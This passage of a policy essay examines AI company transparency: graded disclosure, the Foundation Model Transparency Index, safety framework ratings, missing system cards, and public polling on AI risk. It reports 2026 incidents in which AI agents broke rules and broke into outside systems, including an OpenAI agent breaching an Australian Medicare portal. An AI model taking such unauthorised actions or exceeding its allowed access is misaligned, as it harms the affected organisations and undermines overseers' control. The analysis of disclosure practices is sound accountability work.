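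Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so he has no statistics on how rare panic is. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) focus instead on the people in charge, who may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

People fleeing a fire can see the danger, whereas warnings about AI usually concern harm that is uncertain and may be years away. The exceptions Clarke accepts, in which societies overreacted to fears about witches and drugs, may be more relevant here. A similar overreaction to AI could produce bad laws. But voters who demand strict regulation after hearing the evidence are not panicking, though they may be mistaken, and companies should not be the ones to prevent bad laws by controlling what voters know.

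False reassurance can also make people distrust later warnings. While destroying its stock of chemical weapons, the US Army said that none of the chemicals could escape. When some did, the Army said there had been no danger. Clarke reports that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and he worries that they might not believe it in a real emergency. If an AI company plays down a risk to keep people calm, they might ignore its next warning.

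### Information that misleads or goes unused

Some philosophers doubt that publishing more information makes people better informed. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argues that transparency can improve trust but can also create new ways to deceive the public. People who must publish their reasons may give reasons that look good and keep the real ones to themselves. A developer could release hundreds of accurate pages that leave readers with a false impression.

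Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that transparency can damage expert judgement even when nobody lies. Experts may come to act only on reasons the public can understand, even though the public needs them to notice things that others miss. A safety researcher might have a well-founded suspicion about a model but no simple number to justify delaying its release. If the company had to defend every decision with published scores, it might ignore the suspicion.

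Seeing a problem also does not mean being able to do something about it. A citizen who reads a worrying system card, for example, usually has no power to delay the model's release. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that people who can see inside a computer system can therefore understand and govern it.

These are serious objections to publishing documents and expecting accountability to follow. Secrecy is still no better, because a company that publishes a misleading summary is harder to catch if nobody else can see the evidence. The objections suggest that disclosure should include a short explanation for ordinary readers, give experts enough access to test it, and reach someone with the power to act.

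### Graded disclosure

Graded disclosure gives different people different amounts of detail, depending on what they need to do with it. Suppose a developer tests a new model that its staff already use but the public cannot. The test finds that the model gives people without scientific training dangerous help with biology, enough to cross a limit in the company's safety framework. A sensible division of the information might look like this:

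| Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The finding in plain language, how certain it is, who can use the model, what safeguards apply and a notice that the company has withheld details | The test questions, the model's answers and the methods used to obtain them | Judge the company's conduct and press for action |
| An independent evaluator | Secure access to the model, the test method, the scores and any answers its biology specialists need to check | The weights and unrelated trade secrets | Repeat the test, try to defeat the safeguards and check that the public account is fair |
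| A regulator | An immediate report of the finding, the evaluator's full assessment, and records of who has used the model and who approved that use | Hazardous detail that its staff do not need for a decision | Ask for more evidence and, if the law allows, restrict the model or require better safeguards |

The public statement could say that the model gave untrained people meaningful help with work relevant to biological weapons, that an outside organisation had confirmed this, and that the company had restricted internal use. It should not identify the organism or the part of the work where the model helped most, because either detail could create an attention hazard by showing malicious actors where to focus. The company should inform the regulator before the public. If it needed time to fix a safeguard, it could reasonably delay the public statement for a short period, but it should set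 a deadline so that the delay does not become permanent.

Redwood Research's proposals for redaction would make this arrangement more trustworthy. The company would publish its redaction rules, which would let it remove only very dangerous information and important intellectual property that has little bearing on risk. It would say clearly when a removed passage was relevant to the level of risk. Named outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check whether it had followed its rules and say publicly whether the redactions had removed key evidence. The company could respond to their concerns before publication.

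The evaluator must also be free to disagree with the company in public. In this example, it should be able to say that the safeguards were inadequate, provided that it did not explain how to defeat them. Otherwise, the public would have only the company's word for what the secret evidence contained. Graded disclosure also depends heavily on the regulator's independence and expertise, since most people could not check its decision themselves.

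### The AI 2040 transparency plan

AI 2040 proposes much greater openness as part of a future agreement between the United States and China to make AI development safe. It compares four arrangements and estimates what share of new algorithms would leak under each:

| Arrangement | What people outside the research sites would see | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, including code and algorithms | About 67% |
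| Filtered transparency | Partly redacted reports approved by both countries | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors could not leave or send information out | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | No such research would take place | No new algorithms to leak |

AI 2040 favours total research transparency. Companies would still own the data centres where they developed models, but monitors from both countries would check that the companies logged their work. Anyone could request most of these records, and whatever left a site would go into a free public database. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out model weights, which are very large files. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

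The main argument for publication, like Kokotajlo's, is that small groups make mistakes. If only officials and company staff can see the evidence, the officials have to rely on the people they regulate for advice. Showing it to academics and rival companies would help, because rivals have good reason to expose reckless behaviour, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation of the whole industry. If the evidence were published, nobody would have to rely on companies or government-approved experts to interpret it. The drawback is that secret projects would obtain more algorithms, which AI 2040 judges less dangerous than poor regulation.

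If the leakage estimates are roughly right, filtered transparency would protect only about half of new algorithms, while excluding most experts from the debate about safety. But AI 2040 calls the figures very rough and says they do not come from security experts. If careful filtering could prevent most leaks, the case for total openness would be weaker.

The biological example is hard to fit into the plan. AI 2040 would put anything that should not be public in a database that no human could view directly, and most other records in a database that anyone could request them from. Evaluators could not read the model's dangerous answers for themselves if they were stored in the first database, and the answers could become public if they were stored in the second. The plan would therefore need an intermediate level of access for this kind of evidence, even if it published almost everything else.

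The plan also assumes that both governments can monitor the data centres and limit how quickly companies improve their algorithms. AI 2040 expects the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose total transparency. Without such an agreement, a company that adopted total transparency alone would give its algorithms to competitors who could keep their own secret.

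## How complete is what companies publish about safety?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A high score on the index does not mean that a company's models are safe.

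### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its 100 indicators, which are questions worth one point each, into three groups. Thirty-four are about the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 are about how people use it and what the company does after release.

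The researchers asked each of 23 companies to report on its flagship model. Seven agreed and had four weeks to write their reports. The researchers wrote reports on six more companies, using websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent that searched the same sources usually missed less than the human searchers did, but it also returned irrelevant material, so people checked its results. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this sort of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses.

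Two researchers separately scored every indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then received its provisional scores and had a week to respond. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, which raised the mean score by almost 10 points. This right of reply makes mistakes less likely, but it also allows a company to improve its score by putting more effort into dealing with the index.

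To earn the "Risks evaluation" point, for example, a developer must test the model's risks before release and disclose the results at the time of release. Scorers find the results and compare their date with the launch date. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point. Google did not earn it for Gemini 2.5, and its delay in publishing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been enough to disqualify it. The index covers one model per company, so OpenAI could earn the point for o3 in the same year that it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

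### The 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged just over 40 points in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM said one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million in total, so it probably has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer.

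A total score can also hide how much a company discloses about safety in particular. Wan and colleagues give these shares of the available points for five frontier developers and IBM:

| Company | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards built into the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Google | 11% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta | 22% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
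| OpenAI | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about safety than about how they built their models, so a total score of 40 out of 100 does not mean that a company hides 60% of its safety information.

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models could do, but only four published timely results on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company. They also found that eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

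### Has transparency fallen?

The drop in scores from 58 to 40 reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it looks, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. They kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and produced the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They also deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

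Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also covered a different set of companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on public information. This probably explains some of Mistral's 37-point fall. Refusing to submit a report makes a company less transparent, but it is different from removing information that was already public.

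The best evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Such cases support the claim that some companies have become more secretive, but they don't show that the industry became 17 or 18 points less open.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a narrower scorecard published in August 2026, rates nine developers on how well they disclose changes to a model after release. They averaged 44% of the available points, with Meta lowest and OpenAI highest. Every company in the 2025 transparency index had earned the point for publishing a change log, so a log evidently does not guarantee that users can tell what has changed. This matters for safety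 because a system card describes the model that the company tested, and an update can make that description out of date.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework contains promises about future risks, so rating one means judging whether the promises are clear enough to hold the company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. For every score, the researchers published their reasoning, the passages they relied on and a suggested improvement.

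Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the company had crossed its own limit. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which does not commit the companies to taking those steps.

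These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write the evaluation. Companies could reasonably object to his organisation grading them against its own ideas. AI risk management is also much younger than nuclear safety, and a company may have good reason to avoid exact promises about safeguards that nobody has invented yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not match what a company does.

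A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Adopting all these practices at once might be difficult, but each is one that at least one AI company has already committed to.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reached a similar conclusion in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the institute gave no company more than a C+ and accused Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI of "moving the goalposts". Changing a policy can be sensible when a company learns that an old rule does not work, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether the change is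 an improvement if the company doesn't publish what it changed and why.

### Missing, late and unverifiable reports

A company's safety reporting can fail because it publishes nothing, publishes too late, or makes claims that outsiders cannot check.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched the model without a system card, despite Musk's long record of warning about AI. xAI's documentation for the later Grok 4.1 does cover harmful requests, attacks on the model and dangerous uses, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). The same paper reviewed 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards but often shorter. It found that technical topics appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half.

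OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 had no system card because it was not a frontier model. That is a fair reason if the model adds no new danger, but it lets the company decide which models need a report. The same reason would not work for GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), an online post, argues that Pro was probably the world's best model for several dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released the same day, but not for Pro. Its Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. The missing card does not prove that Pro was released without safety evaluations, as the post's title claims. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or may have thought that the tests of Thinking were enough.

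Reports on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are rarer still. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four agents had their own system cards. Many developers instead pointed to the safety of the underlying model. Leon Staufer, who led the work, argues that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

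Some companies have also not published information that the law requires. The European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The researchers reviewed five summaries from other developers and judged four good enough. Some of the summaries came from small open-source teams, so a lack of resources is a poor excuse for the largest companies.

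Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought the delay broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that it was "meager" and lacked important results. He thought Google might either have finished testing but withheld the results until every Google user had access to the model or, much more worryingly, have launched the model before testing was finished.

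Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests behind published safety results, which makes the results harder to trust. In the 2025 transparency index, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If a model has seen the questions before, its score may partly measure memory. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the cards for models anyone can download often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it or when its safeguards fail.

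Long reports can also be incomplete. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review which concluded that the card overstated how much readers could verify. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated training data. They also objected to a hidden safeguard that made the model worse at advanced tasks, which users were not explicitly told about. An outside tester unaware of the safeguard could mistake its effect for a limit on the model's ability. The reviewers thought these two choices were specific to Anthropic. They also concluded that the card played down declines in safety. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and saw them as a pattern among frontier developers.

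*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* points out that most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests. Those tests may be accurate, but the public often cannot verify them independently.

### How quickly companies disclosed incidents in 2026

Incidents can happen long before or after a company publishes a system card. The table shows how four of them became public.

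| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When the public learned of it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules during internal use at Anthropic | Early 2026 | During internal use | April 7, from Anthropic's system card |
| Claude models broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | July 30, from Anthropic |
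| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test | May | Unclear | By late September, from the Wall Street Journal, after which Google confirmed it |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 24, from Australia's prime minister |

These incidents were all eventually disclosed, so they cannot show how many others remain secret. The time between an incident and its disclosure may also overstate how long a company concealed it, because the company may not have noticed it straight away.

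Anthropic announced its July case itself. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model were responsible. Anthropic said the breaches happened because it had configured the tests incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later.

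Google's case also arose in cybersecurity testing. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) says that Gemini gained access to the three companies' systems on its own. Google confirmed the case after the Wall Street Journal reported it, so its confirmation is weaker evidence of willingness to disclose than Anthropic's announcement.

### The Medicare breach

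The Australian case has the most detailed public record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these messages to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government described the impact as minor.

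The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 54 days after the incident. The company had been reviewing billions of training and testing runs, a search it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 14 days after that.

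Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. He said OpenAI had learned that giving partial information early was better. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing the Guardian, adds that he said OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly.

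A company can reasonably delay a public announcement to gather more facts, since an early account could be wrong, but this is a much weaker reason for not warning the owner of a vulnerable website. Services Australia did not take the portal offline until September 15, so other attackers could have used the same weakness before then. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

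The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and Services Australia did not notice it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 but rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on September 19. Meanwhile, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The agency's security chief later replied that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. Officials may have wanted time to investigate and repair the portal, but the messages show that a government can also have reasons to control when the public learns of an incident.

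Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests going back to November 2025. It also told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

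By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Its search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, which makes it more plausible that some of the delay came from the difficulty of finding incidents. That difficulty does not explain the 29 days between recording the Medicare breach and reporting it. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

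## Do company messages change what the public believes about AI risk?

Most American voters expect AI to do more harm than good. AI companies and industry-backed groups have warned them of catastrophe, told them that the danger is under control and urged them to help America beat China. It is hard to tell whether these messages have changed voters' minds, because surveys rarely record why people believe what they do, and the largest experiment described below used news headlines instead of company statements.

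### Warnings, reassurance and China

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This was a single poll taken after the statement, so it cannot show whether the executives persuaded anyone.

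Companies also tell people that they are dealing with the danger. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI answered questions about the Medicare breach by promising closer monitoring and faster warnings. Anthropic combined warning and reassurance in April 2026, when it reported Claude Mythos Preview's misbehaviour and restricted access to the model.

The third message is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that by early March 2026, an industry-backed group called Build American AI was running online ads that asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China". The slogan leaves out how large the American lead is and how much a particular safety rule would reduce it.

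The message about China also helps companies explain why they are building a technology that might cause human extinction. They can argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better for a careful American company to do it. That argument is reasonable if the race is unavoidable, but companies make the race harder to avoid by repeating it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe is good for business, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Others say it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These harms include biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography of real people.

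Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that the risks the public most needs to hear about come from competition for profit and market share, not from rogue models. They want companies to report serious AI failures and dependence on key suppliers in the same filings they use to inform investors of other business risks. Since they wrote in October 2025, AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have broken into other organisations' systems, so models acting on their own are no longer only a future danger. Commercial pressure may still help explain such incidents.

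Defenders of the companies reply that many warnings go against the interests of the people who give them. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least at first. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, a political network that supports tighter regulation. Warnings can also make the whole industry unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and about AI systems that might "kill us all". In his victory speech in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of extinction, NDTV Profit reports.

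Each of these costs could also benefit the company. Restricting a model to selected partners can make it seem more impressive, and a rich company may be able to comply with regulation more easily than a small rival can. Transformer notes that Public First Action, part of the same network, presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

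Several kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere warnings from marketing:

- **Private records.** Sincere executives would express the same fears in internal messages and budgets. Lawsuits eventually produced this kind of evidence about tobacco companies, but there is no comparable archive for AI.
- **Timing.** If warnings are mainly marketing, they should cluster around product launches and fundraising. Sincere ones should also appear when the company has nothing to sell.
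- **Content.** A company using fear as an advertisement would stress how powerful its model is and say little about the failure of its own safeguards.
- **Sacrifice.** A company that believes its warnings should sometimes delay a profitable product, or support a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

The Mythos Preview system card is mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives for warning the public. Anthropic published it when it announced the model, which fits a marketing motive, but Anthropic also admitted in it that the company's 24-hour check had missed serious problems. A warning can be both sincere and good for sales, so even much better evidence might show only which motive mattered more.

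David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, makes almost the opposite accusation. He blames public fear on Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which he says paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. Sacks's comparison is poor evidence because the two countries differ in their politics, news media and recent economic history as well as in their exposure to safety campaigners. He would need to show that opinion changed only where the campaign reached people.

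### How the messages reach people

Executives publish essays and give interviews under their own names, and journalists quote them. This lets a company reach people who would never open a system card, for almost no money. Executives can also choose whose products to warn about. Strauss and O'Reilly quote OpenAI's Sam Altman calling the algorithms that select social media posts "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", meaning the first widely used AI systems with the wrong goals. This is a real warning about AI, but it is mostly about other companies' products.

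Issue advertising promotes a policy or an industry without asking people to vote for a candidate. The main example is Build American AI, which began in late 2025 as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future has to name its donors, who include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer traced $500,000 of its money to Leading the Future by the end of 2025, but could not find out whether AI companies or executives had also given to it directly.

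In November 2025, Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) quotes Nathan Leamer, director of Build American AI, as saying there was "broad public demand" for this. The group later pointed to more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to recruit them, about a dollar per supporter. Some of these ads said that Congress "must act now", which could easily appeal to someone who wanted stricter rules. Signing up is therefore weak evidence that a person agrees with the group, and weaker evidence that an ad changed their mind.

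By August 2026, the group was also defending data centres, which use a lot of electricity and had become a major election issue. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reported the start of the campaign. Build American AI then ordered at least $2.5 million of television advertising in Ohio, part of more than $5 million across Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). One ad credited data centres with creating over 95,000 jobs in the state. The ads did not endorse a candidate.

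Some political ads by AI groups are not about AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may help elect a friendly politician, but voters learn nothing about AI from them.

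Paid influencers are harder to trace, because a sponsored post can look like a personal opinion. Philip Dowdell identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI (*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Model Republic, November 2026). Most of the articles favoured the industry or the Trump administration's policies, and some attacked people worried about AI as "doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, but one that did also named Build American AI.

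Dowdell inferred the payments from tracking addresses hidden in the links, which matched those of a marketing company called Urban Legend. This is good evidence of organised promotion, but it does not show who paid for each campaign. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", so not all of them should be treated as messages from AI companies in general. Government allies also run campaigns. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes one, started by a former White House official, that promotes Trump's AI policies and the aim of staying ahead of China.

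Companies can also influence opinion by paying for research, as tobacco manufacturers did. AI developers run most of the published safety tests themselves, so even a critical news story may depend on what a company chose to measure. It is unclear how strongly company funding affects the conclusions of academic research on AI risk, or whether the public would notice.

### What Americans believe

Two-thirds of voters in the November 3, 2026 midterm elections thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that interviewers would visit more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races, and that the national sample would probably exceed 75,000, including phone and online interviews. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*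 (2026) also found that most voters expected more harm than good. The two findings may not be independent, because American broadcasters have often shared their exit polling.

Earlier surveys also found more pessimism than optimism about AI's effect on society. The table compares the exit poll with results from Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, Blue Rose Research (2026), NBC News (2026), Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions are paraphrased.

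| Survey and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, November 14–17, 2025 | 1,005 registered voters | Is AI good or bad for society in general? | 37% good |
| Blue Rose Research, January 22–25, 2026 | 8,559 people from online panels | Are you optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society? | 18% optimistic, 39% pessimistic, 29% not sure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive, equal or negative? | 17% positive, 32% equal, 42% negative |
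| NBC News, February 27–March 3, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or the reverse? | 34% benefits, 57% risks |
| Fox News, April 17–20, 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Is your opinion of AI favourable or unfavourable? | 43% favourable, 54% unfavourable |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Same as in February–March | 18% positive, 35% equal, 39% negative |
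| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI help society more or harm it more? | About two-thirds harm |

People worry most about harms close to their own lives. In the summer Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Medical research was an exception, with 57% of Annenberg's spring respondents expecting AI to help it.

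Personal experience with AI may matter more than what companies say about it. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI might reassure people, or people who dislike it might avoid it.

Few voters treat AI as their main concern. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of respondents chose AI from a list as their most important issue, while 29% chose the cost of living. Yet over half of voters in the CBS exit poll called data centres a major factor in their vote. Someone can care about an issue without ranking it first, and data centres also raise questions about electricity, water and local land.

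### How a question affects the answer

Two of the polls in the table, taken at about the same time, give different impressions of how pessimistic the public is. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of NBC's respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But only 42% of Annenberg's respondents expected a negative impact.

The answer choices probably explain much of this gap. Annenberg let people say that the impact would be equally positive and negative, and about a third did. In the NBC poll, only 9% gave neither of the two main answers, so many people with mixed feelings probably picked a side. The polls also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the answer choices. NBC interviewed registered voters, while Annenberg interviewed adults. They also asked different questions, and someone could think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits but still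 expect the next ten years to turn out fairly well.

The same problem makes it risky to compare the exit poll with earlier surveys. The increase from 57% in March to two-thirds in November might reflect growing concern, a different question, or the fact that midterm voters are not typical of all registered voters. The Annenberg survey is better for measuring change because it put the same question to mostly the same people twice.

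### Have the messages worked?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In Annenberg's spring interviews, which ended less than three weeks earlier, 42% of people expected AI to have a negative impact. In its summer interviews, which began in June, 39% did, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If company warnings strongly affected public opinion, pessimism might have risen.

Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the survey could detect a large shift. The announcement therefore probably did not cause a large and lasting rise in pessimism. But the survey could have missed a small effect, other news could have cancelled it out, and many respondents may never have heard of the model.

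The message about data centres does not seem to have won over the public either. Build American AI's television campaign began after opposition had risen sharply. By the election, CBS News found majorities against local data centres in every Senate battleground, including Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won after attacking his opponent's support for them. The ads might still have stopped opposition from growing further, but testing that would require comparing similar places that did and did not see them.

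Leamer was partly right about demand for a national policy. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI and only 15% preferred the states, although a third were unsure. But 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI, and by the summer 58% of Republicans thought so. Many people who want a national policy therefore probably want stricter regulation. Transformer found that Build American AI's website had a model letter for asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

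The message about China is even harder to judge. In April, Fox News found that competitiveness with other countries was the only subject on which more voters thought AI helped the United States (38%) than hurt it (32%). In Annenberg's spring survey, just 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one. Some people may have taken a negative impact to mean that AI would make the rivalry worse. Neither question tested whether people would accept more risk to stay ahead.

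### Experiments on risk messages

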